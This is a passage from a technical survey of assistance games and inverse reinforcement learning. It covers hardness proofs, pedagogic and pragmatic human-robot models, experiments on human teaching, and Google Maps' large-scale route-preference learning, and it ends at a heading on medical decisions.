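The modified update removes the computation needed to plan for the human, but the remaining computation is still as large as an ordinary POMDP's. With three actions per player, the robot has 3 one-step plans, 81 two-step plans and 1.6 million three-step plans before the planner discards any. Malik and colleagues limited the game to two turns in a small pilot study with people, because only the approximate method could handle longer games and they had no guarantee of how good its solutions would be. They acknowledge that they are far from solving real-world problems, where states and actions are continuous and have many dimensions.

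Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that for several kinds of POMDP, a fast algorithm guaranteed to come within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best policy's value either doesn't exist or is unlikely to.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for an assistance problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it in the same class as POMDPs in general, even though the goal is the only thing hidden from the robot. This holds even if the robot knows how likely the human is to take each action for each goal, and every action has a predictable effect. POMDPs with predictable effects are in an easier class when no human is involved, but the human's random choices make the problem as hard as the general case.

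In their proof, an assistant and a human take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The formula is a list of conditions, and the human's secret goal is to satisfy one of them. The human sets variables at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the game is over. The assistant can be certain of success only if it can satisfy every condition at once, whatever the human does, and deciding whether it can is a famously hard problem. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, where people's actions usually reveal something about what they want.

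### Problems with helpful structure

Fern and Tadepalli proposed *helper actions* as a more realistic class of problems. Before each of the human's moves, the assistant offers to help with one action, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. If that action suits the human's goal, the human accepts it and the pair earn one point. If it doesn't, the human ignores the offer and loses nothing.

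Finding the best assistant is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple assistant does nearly as well. It keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done and, without planning ahead, offers the action that suits the goals with the greatest total prior probability.

Each rejected offer at least halves the total prior probability of the goals on the list. If the offer would have suited half of this total or more, the rejection rules those goals out. If it would have suited less than half, then so would the action that the human took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable one. Only goals that fit the human's action stay on the list, so again less than half of the total is left. For a goal g, the number of rejected offers is therefore at most

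log₂( 1 / P(g) )

The assistant makes at most three bad offers with eight equally likely recipes, and at most seven with 226 equally likely folders, however long the task lasts. The average number of bad offers can't exceed the entropy of the prior, which is low when a few goals are much more common than the rest. If the assistant has the wrong prior, this limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the assistant's.

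Fern and Tadepalli say this explains some of the good results in Fern and colleagues' 2007 paper. A proof that a class of problems is hard means only that no fast method solves every problem in the class perfectly. It doesn't rule out a fast method that makes a few mistakes, or one that works on all the problems a designer will meet.

The guarantee assumes that the human is competent without help, recognises good offers, and is never harmed by bad ones. A bad folder suggestion does no harm, but a robot arm that moves a cup of coffee towards the wrong place might. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes another manageable class of problems, in which the robot can identify the goal in a single step.

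### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Malik and colleagues' planner calculates what both the human and the robot should do, but a real human never sees the calculation. Several joint plans may also be equally good. For example, one tap on the table could mean coffee and two taps tea, or the other way round, and either code works perfectly if both players use it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner can choose any optimal plan, whereas players who learn independently may each follow a different one.

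The July 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addresses this by having both players learn over T rounds of a very short game. In each round, the human sees their current preference θ and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant never sees θ, but unlike the robot in the 2016 game, it sees the reward, so it can learn which responses work.

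Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen after seeing the whole sequence of preferences:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned)

Regret is measured against a fraction α of what the best pair would have earned. The new algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the players will eventually average at least about 0.57.

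With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ human policies and 5⁵ assistant policies, making more than 30 billion possible pairs. Only the assistant's policies need to be searched, however, because once the assistant's responses are fixed, the human can pick the best action separately for each preference, as in Malik and colleagues' update.

An assistant's policy is like a breakfast menu with one entry for each human action, such as porridge for one tap and eggs for two. The human picks the entry they like best that day. Adding an entry to a long menu usually helps less than adding it to a short one, because the new entry matters only on days when the human prefers it to all the others. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*, and researchers already had fast methods for maximising them approximately.

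A simple case shows where the 63 per cent comes from. Suppose the human has five signals, and some set of five breakfasts would together satisfy every mood the human is ever in. A planner that can't find this set might build a menu by repeatedly adding the breakfast that satisfies the most remaining moods. Each addition satisfies at least a fifth of the remaining moods, so after five additions at most 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, are unsatisfied. With more signals, this limit rises towards 1/e, or 37 per cent, which leaves at least 63 per cent satisfied. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that can handle preferences arriving one at a time, with the same 63 per cent guarantee.

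The players can learn separately if the human runs the full calculation for both of them and plays the human's part, while the assistant learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this works well if the human's calculation rarely changes its policy and the assistant adapts quickly when it does. The total regret over T rounds then grows roughly like T^(3/4), so making the average regret ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the human can use a string of actions to tell the assistant about each new policy. The total regret then grows roughly like √T, and the same reduction in average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds.

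The algorithm requires the assistant to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, but the human has to run an optimisation algorithm over both players' policies and follow its instructions. Real people don't make decisions this way, so the theorem shows that two cooperating programs can learn efficiently, but not that a person and a program will.

### Why efficient algorithms stop at 63 per cent

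Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share of the best reward unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. In the breakfast example, the items are moods, each breakfast is the set of moods it satisfies, and the number of signals limits how many breakfasts can go on the menu. A good policy for the assistant is therefore a good solution to the coverage problem. Uriel Feige had earlier shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice of sets covers every item from cases where every choice covers little more than 63 per cent of them. A learning algorithm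 that reliably did better than 63 per cent could tell these cases apart.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single round in which the planner knows the reward function and the probability of every preference, so the difficulty doesn't come from learning. A single round can be written as a very short assistance game, so longer games must be at least as hard in the worst case. The result also explains the limits of Malik and colleagues' update, which removes the search over human policies but still has to choose a robot response to every human action. With 20 actions for each player, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to choose those responses, and the proof implies that no algorithm can always find the best one quickly unless P = NP.

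However, the hard cases are unusual. In them, the human has fewer signals than preferences, and the breakfasts satisfy overlapping sets of moods in a pattern designed to mislead the planner. If the human had a separate signal for every preference and could send it without penalty, the assistant could learn the best response to each signal and the problem would be easy. A designer can make an assistance game much easier to solve by giving people more ways to express their preferences, provided that the assistant understands what they express.

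The repeated game also leaves out much of what makes assistance games interesting. Each round ends after one action by each player, so the assistant can't ask a question and use the answer later in the same task. The preference may change between rounds, so unlike the robot in the 2016 game, the assistant doesn't gradually learn what one person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

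They also assume that the preferences don't depend on what the players do. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the players could fall short of the best fixed pair by a constant amount per round forever. With three preferences and two signals, this shortfall is at least one sixth of the maximum reward. Real preferences can also change in response to an assistant, though no adversary chooses them. In Spizzirri's example, users' idea of consent shifts as they come to trust an assistant.

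For longer tasks with many goals, researchers have so far had to do without such guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, for instance, uses neural networks to guide its search.

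## Whether people teach the machine as the theory expects

The optimal solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, but designers can install only the robot's. The benefits depend on the person following the human's policy, which usually involves some teaching. A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a *pragmatic* robot assumes this when interpreting those actions. A *literal* human does the task as though alone, and a *literal* robot assumes that people do this, as in ordinary IRL.

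### What teaching is worth in the office game

In the paperclips-and-staples game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A literal human makes two paperclips if θ is above one half and two staples if it is below.

1. When θ is above one half, it averages three quarters, so the human's two paperclips are worth 1.5 on average.
2. The robot sees the paperclips and estimates θ at three quarters. It makes 90 more, worth 67.5 on average, because the mixed batch of 50 each is worth only 50.
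3. The same happens with staples when θ is below one half, so the expected total is 1.5 + 67.5 = 69.

This goes wrong when θ is close to one half. At θ = 0.49, the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot adds 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead made one of each item, worth 1, the robot would infer that the human values both equally and make the mixed batch, worth 50. The combined value would be 4.1 higher, although the human's own items would be worth 0.02 less.

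To find out when this is worthwhile, compare the totals. Two paperclips lead to 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. These are equal at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554, and by symmetry the lower cut-off is 41/92, or about 0.446. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human makes one of each between these values in the optimal pair of policies. This happens with probability 10/92. The rest of the time, the pair makes 92 of the preferred item, for an average total of 71.5. The expected total is therefore

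(10/92) · 51 + (82/92) · 71.5 ≈ 69.27

Teaching adds only 0.27, or 0.4 per cent. Even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise the total only to 69.28, so there was little to gain. The robot follows the same policy in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the human.

### Demonstrations that teach

Teaching should matter more when the robot has more to learn. In the 2016 paper's simulations, a program playing the human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting square. Each square's reward depended on its distance from 3 or 10 fixed points. The robot knew where the points were but had to infer their values with a standard IRL method.

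A literal demonstrator simply collected as much reward as it could. In the paper's example, it went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) adds up the features along the route, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with reward parameters θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about matching that total. In the example, this demonstrator visited a second good area as well as the best one.

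Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the demonstrators on 500 random values of θ for each number of points. They measured the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the routes implied by the estimate and the true value, and the distance between the two sets of rewards. The teaching demonstrator did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001). Teaching helped most when the robot expected a moderately reliable human, because many values of θ predict the same behaviour if the human is assumed to be perfect, or if the human is assumed to act at random.

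Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse, in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison 50 times on a 10 × 10 grid. They wrote their own code because the original paper provided none. Teaching generally helped, but they found the results less conclusive because of the wide variation, especially in lost reward.

A program did the teaching in both studies. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people teach too. They asked some participants to do a task and others to show it to a partner who would learn from them. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Those showing the task took a route that helped to rule out the other goals in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing it.

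In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them two points. People who were showing the task walked over a wider variety of safe colours than people who were just doing it. They also went back over the same tiles more often, with an average of 1.38 repeat visits against 0.10. A standard IRL method, which assumes that nobody is teaching, still learned the rewards more accurately from the showing group's demonstrations.

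These participants believed they were teaching another person, and the researchers had told them to give a demonstration. People left to choose might teach differently. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning to clean a floor and to push a box of medication, and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers described demonstrations. Others proposed rewards and penalties, corrections, information such as a map of the room, or deliberately leaving the robot alone. The participants could only watch, so the study shows how people imagine teaching. Still, a robot designed to learn only from demonstrations could not interpret most of these kinds of help.

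### Cooking with a partner who teaches

Teaching can achieve more if the robot expects it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let both players take the other into account. They kept the Boltzmann formula for the human, but made the value of an action depend on the robot's belief b:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) )

Q includes the effect of the human's action on what the robot will believe and do next. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the action, so Q and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, and the planner has to find versions of both that are consistent. The formula contains no separate reward for teaching, so the human teaches only because a better-informed robot cooks better.

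In a simulated kitchen with four recipes, this pair made the right meal 97 per cent of the time with β = 5, compared with 46 per cent for IRL. The advantage nearly disappeared when the human was unreliable (β = 1), with success rates of 29 and 24 per cent.

Malik and colleagues examined how such a pair communicates. In their example, the human wants either a sandwich (one unit of meat and two of bread) or a soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes), and the robot prepares meat first. A literal human who wants soup might start with any of the three ingredients, so starting with bread leaves the robot unsure. In the joint solution, a human who wants soup always starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would be wasteful for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup.

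With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the joint solution always produced the right meal, while IRL failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then varied the pairings of human and robot, so that the robot's expectations about the human could be wrong. The table gives the success rates with four recipes, where "noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Simulated human | Robot expects rational teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects rational literal human | Robot expects noisy literal human | Average |
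|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

As in the office game, most of the benefit came from the human's behaviour, which mattered far more than the robot's assumptions about it. A robot designed for a rational, literal human did as well with a pedagogic human as robots designed for pedagogic humans did.

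Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The participants cooked with two virtual robots. They were told that one, the pragmatic robot, was a "student" that expected to be taught and that the other was an "observer" that didn't. They had two turns to make the meal, and the number of possible recipes ranged from two to five. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful only with five recipes, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

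Ten people preferred the pragmatic robot, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one reported trying to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either. This is encouraging for the theory, but each person tried each number of recipes only once per robot, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

### Which assumption is safer

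A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to decide which mistake to risk. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the choice with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, gives a probability of two thirds that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, becomes certain that it is forbidden, and may be wrong if the human was literal. A literal robot with a pedagogic human is less sure than it could be.

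Milli and Dragan prove that the first mismatch is never better than the second in any game where both players earn the same reward. Let U be the expected reward, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robots. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one requires only that the pedagogic human do at least as well as the literal human when each is paired with a literal robot, so people don't have to teach perfectly.

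The literal robot therefore does better in the worst case. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach, how much a pragmatic robot gains with those who do, and how much it loses with those who don't.

Milli and Dragan tested this on real behaviour, using Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile demonstrations. The robots had to work out which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with people trying to teach. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when both learned from people trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. In simulations, where the simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

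One explanation is that people who try to teach don't do so consistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the people who were teaching, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching explains only part of the problem, because the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that affected the pragmatic robot more.

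Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of its teachers, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The model fitted people far better, but the robot inferred the rewards no more accurately. They prove that a model which predicts behaviour better can make inference worse. Put in kitchen terms, their example has three coffee drinkers, of whom two open the left cupboard and one the fridge, and six tea drinkers, of whom two open the fridge and four the right cupboard. One model has all these proportions right. A second reverses the tea drinkers' proportions, so it predicts their behaviour worse, but it can infer who wants which drink more accurately.

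If the robot assumes that coffee and tea are equally popular, the first, accurate model gives even odds when someone opens the fridge, while the second gives tea a probability of two thirds, which is correct for this group. But the second model does better here only because the robot's assumption is also wrong. Tea drinkers are twice as common, and a robot that knew this would get the right answer from the first model.

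Milli and Dragan conclude that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that rely on more elaborate teaching. Their evidence comes from one small task and one model of teaching, so the pragmatic robot might still outperform the simple one given a better model.

### Getting past the inference ceiling

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac defended the pragmatic robot, arguing that a literal one can leave people with no way to get what they want. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place, with the human going first. The human may want a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

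Let b be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the wide shape. A human who wants it should place a block at the side. A literal human who wants the tall shape would place the first block at the side or on top equally often, since the shape needs both. When the human places a block at the side, the literal robot's probability of the wide shape therefore rises to

b / ( b + ½(1 − b) ) = 2b / (1 + b)

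Lazarski and Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*, because it holds even if the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational. With b = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the human puts the first block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Both first moves lead to the tall shape, as they do whenever b is below one third.

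They get past the ceiling with four levels of reasoning:

1. H0, the literal human, acts as though alone.
2. R1, the literal robot, reads the human's action as H0's and usually, but not always, makes the response that looks best.
3. H2, the pedagogic human, predicts how R1 will respond to each action and chooses accordingly.
4. R3, the pragmatic robot, reads the human's action as H2's and makes the best response.

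With b = 0.25, suppose R1 picks its responses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. After a side block, it adds another at the side 40 per cent of the time. After a top block, it adds a second on top 12 per cent of the time. H2 can then expect these rewards:

| Shape the human wants | First block at the side | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational H2 places the first block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, so R3 can identify the goal from a single block and complete either shape. H2 has a reason to prefer these moves only because R1 occasionally makes mistakes. If R1 always chose the response that looked best, both first moves would earn the same for each shape.

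R3's confidence also depends on how reliable it assumes H2 to be. With the other assumptions unchanged, a side block raises R3's probability for the wide shape to 86 per cent if R3 assumes that H2's β is 5, but to only 40 per cent if it assumes that β is 1.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. Each goal must have its own best teaching actions, shared with no other goal, and using them must lose no reward compared with a team in which the robot already knows the goal. The office game meets neither condition. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and the human has to give up a little reward to signal indifference. They leave to future work the cases where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

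All the block-building results are calculations from the models, with no human participants, so they don't show whether people would choose H2's moves. This matters because a literal human who wants the tall shape will place the first block at the side half the time, and R3 will then complete the wrong shape. The average rewards with b = 0.25 and perfectly rational players are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
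|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

These match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the pragmatic robot earns more on average if over a third of people teach as it expects. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In this example, people can get either shape from the pragmatic robot once they know which block to place first, while the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever they do. This is a good argument for a robot that someone uses every day and can learn to steer, but a weaker one for a robot used by someone new to it.

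### Several equally good conventions

Even a person who wants to teach may use a code the robot doesn't expect, as with the taps that could mean coffee or tea. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, a human who wants a sandwich could start with bread instead of waiting, and this would work equally well if the robot knew that only people who want soup start with tomatoes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not be the only one either.

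People often solve such problems by settling on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. Lazarski and Fisac's robot uses literal behaviour as its focal point. A side block comes to mean the wide shape because a literal human would always place one if they wanted the wide shape, but only sometimes if they wanted the tall shape. This gives both players a starting point without prior agreement, provided that the human also reasons from literal behaviour.

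In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the coordination problem to future work. Instead of searching for the best pair of policies, designers can fix a model of how people behave and search only for the assistant's best response to it. The assistant's performance then depends on how well the model captures the codes that people use.

Another option is to prepare the robot for many conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that ensures variety by generating conventions that work badly with one another, then trains an agent on all of them. With human partners in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, this agent scored higher than agents trained only with copies of themselves, and people rated it more highly.

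People may also change their behaviour once the robot adapts to them. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), a machine repeatedly estimated how 20 people responded to it and adjusted its policy to suit its own objective. They adjusted in turn, and their typical behaviour moved from one equilibrium towards another. A robot that learns its users' code before deployment may therefore have to keep learning it afterwards.

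## Inverse reinforcement learning at scale in Google Maps

A machine that only watches people avoids the problem of conventions, because nobody has to teach it. Google used this approach to choose routes in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million recorded trips, in what they call the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Rawat and Rust still called it the largest published application, although their wording closely follows the original paper's.

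The system uses plain IRL and is not an assistance game. It keeps a single best estimate of the reward function instead of a probability distribution over many, never queries users, and applies the same reward function to everyone in a region. Because travellers enter their destination, the system only has to infer how they weigh travel time against factors such as distance and road surface, whereas the robot in an assistance game usually has to infer the goal as well.

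### Why IRL needs so much computation

Most IRL methods improve their estimate of the reward function in many small steps. At each step, the program compares the routes people took with the routes it would expect from people who had the estimated reward function. It then raises the reward for whatever people chose more often than expected and lowers it for whatever they chose less often. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the rule is

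change in θ ∝ (features of the observed routes) − (expected features of the predicted routes)

The program can calculate the first term once. To calculate the second, it has to solve a planning problem again at every step, because θ changes each time. Rawat and Rust describe this as an outer loop that searches for the reward function and an inner loop that does the planning.

Each round of the simplest planning method takes computation proportional to |A| · |S|², and a method that needs fewer rounds takes |S|³ per round. Google's road network has 200 million states, so |S|³ would be 8 × 10²⁴. Road networks are much easier than this worst case because each stretch of road usually leads to fewer than ten others, but every destination creates a slightly different planning problem. Barnes (2023) writes in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that it seemed impossible at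 first to fit the network into memory for even one training step.

### How Google reduced the computation

Each state in the model is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. Rewards are zero or negative, so they work like penalties. They depend on features such as the segment's predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type.

Learning rewards takes much less storage here than learning a policy, which needs separate instructions for every destination. A complete table of those instructions would be 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. After training, Google calculates every reward in the road network once and stores the results. When someone asks for directions, a fast search program finds the route with the highest total reward.

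The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each in parallel. A region couldn't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the planner has to consider every reasonable route between the start and end of a trip. The models performed worse in one another's regions, which suggests that they had learned some local preferences.

The researchers also compressed the road network. The software reserves memory for the same number of exits on every segment, so a few complicated junctions make it reserve memory that most segments don't use. The researchers split those junctions into simpler ones and merged any segment that had only one exit with the segment after it. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times as fast in a test area, with almost no effect on route quality.

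A third improvement gave the planner better starting values. The standard method, *maximum entropy IRL*, starts with a value for the destination alone and works outwards one segment per round. The new version starts with the value of the best route from every segment, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find with little computation. This made training 16 per cent faster without reducing accuracy.

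The main new algorithm, *receding horizon inverse planning*, combines two kinds of planner. Suppose a driver can take either of two routes to work, worth −2 and −2.1. A deterministic planner predicts that everyone will take the first. A probabilistic planner predicts that 52 per cent will take the first and 48 per cent the second, which is more realistic, but it has to take every possible route into account. The new algorithm uses the probabilistic planner for the next H segments and the deterministic one after that:

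1. It finds the value v(s) of the best route to the destination from every segment s.
2. It updates these values H times, using

   v(s) ← log Σ exp( r(s, a) + v(s′) )

   where the sum runs over the possible turns a, and s′ is the segment that each turn leads to.
3. It simulates travellers who start at points along the observed route, choose probabilistically for H segments, and then take the best route to the destination.
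4. It compares their routes with the observed one and adjusts the rewards.

Several older methods are special cases of this one. With H = 1, the algorithm reduces to a model of travellers as Boltzmann-rational, and with no limit on H, it reduces to the maximum causal entropy model. The best routes came from H = 10, which also made training 70 per cent faster than ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering all the nearby options but only approximating what comes later. If so, H = 10 would be a better model of people as well as a faster one to train, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

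### The trips and the results

The training data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation mode, with identifying details removed. The researchers trained and tested the system on trips from different dates. They excluded trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. This removes noise, but probably also evidence of some real preferences, since someone driving to enjoy the view may well make a loop.

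The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments, so 110 million trips provide roughly ten billion observations of where someone went next. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years on a cluster of V100 graphics processors, or about 12,000 processor-hours. To save computation, the researchers first compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham.

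The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the route someone took. The hand-set penalties discourage things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

| Method | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine test areas | Two-wheelers, nine test areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Best other IRL method | Not tested | 50.1% | 55.5% |
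| Receding horizon method | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The new method matched about 16 per cent more car trips worldwide than the hand-set penalties did, and 24 per cent more trips by two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. The researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, although Barnes's post describes both improvements as global.

The new algorithm contributed little of this improvement, and its clearer advantage is speed. In the test areas, it beat the next-best IRL method by 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant and consider their test conservative, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

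The form of the reward function mattered much more. The receding horizon method matched 45.5 per cent of car trips in the test areas with a weighted sum of features, and 46.3 per cent with a small neural network. The figure rose to 50.3 per cent when the researchers added a separate adjustable number for every possible turn from one road segment to another. These 360 million numbers account for more than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties.

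### What a matching route does not prove

Some of those numbers correct errors in the map. A road in Nottingham had a gate across it, so Google's data marked it as private and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate was almost never closed, and people regularly drove through. The model learned a large positive number for that segment, which cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large negative number for a road that the map wrongly listed as drivable. Both corrections produce better routes, but they reflect facts about the roads more than what drivers value.

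An exact match is also a strict measure, because one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent for cars worldwide. No system that suggests one route could match every trip, because people travelling between the same two places often take different routes.

The trips are also imperfect evidence of what people prefer. Everyone in the data had navigation switched on, so many were presumably following Google's suggestions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) points out that routes selected by a platform may not reveal the population's preferences. If the app never suggests a pleasant back road, few people will take it, and IRL may infer that they dislike it.

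Tran and colleagues distinguish reproducing people's routes from recovering their preferences. Suppose a driver takes a detour around a toll road every morning, either because she objects to the toll or because she has to drop a child at school on the way. A flexible reward function can fit the detour in either case and predict tomorrow's trip correctly. But if the toll were abolished, she would probably change her route in the first case and not in the second.

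A stronger test is to change something and see whether the model predicts how people respond. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model of people's choices, fitted to the control group in a field experiment, accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour. Barnes and colleagues mention improvements for users in live experiments but give no figures. They acknowledge that, despite their filtering, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. Reward ambiguity is less of a concern, because Google uses the rewards on the same roads where the system learned them.

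### How much data IRL needs

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), which covers self-driving vehicles, lists a high demand for data among the main challenges for IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this more precise for one method, which first learns how people behave and then infers their rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the inferred rewards is at most about

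( C / (1 − γ) ) · ( ε + √( d₁ / n ) + √( d₂ / (p · n) ) )

Here n is the number of observed steps, and every available action has probability at least p. The numbers d₁ and d₂ measure the complexity of the two functions the method has to learn, one for long-term values and one for behaviour. C is large when the data rarely cover the situations needed for the calculation, and ε is the error that remains when the chosen functions are too simple.

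According to this formula, halving the two terms that depend on n takes four times as much data. Looking further ahead takes even more, because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound ten times larger, and offsetting that takes 100 times as much data. Predictable people are also hard to learn from. If p falls from 25 per cent to 1 per cent, keeping the last term the same size takes 25 times as much data. No amount of data reduces ε. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, so a method may need less data in practice.

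It helps explain why routing suits IRL, though it doesn't apply directly to Google's model, which has no discounting. Ordinary use of the app supplies a huge number of demonstrations. Ten billion observations average nearly 30 for each of the 360 million turns, though turns on busy roads have far more than those on quiet ones. The Minecraft trial by Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, had only a small set of recordings of people.

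The dynamics are also known. Turning left at a junction always leads to the same street, so the planner doesn't need data to learn what actions do. Rawat and Rust give this as one of two reasons why an earlier study of taxi routes in Shanghai succeeded. The other is that the researchers only wanted to match observed routes, not predict how drivers would respond to a change.

Finally, mistakes do little harm, because a bad suggestion usually wastes a few minutes and the driver can ignore it. Google can therefore try a new model on real users and compare the results. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies deploy reinforcement learning more often where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback. They also tend to restrict it to one component of a larger system, as Google restricts IRL to setting the rewards for its route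 search.

### A harder case: medical decisions

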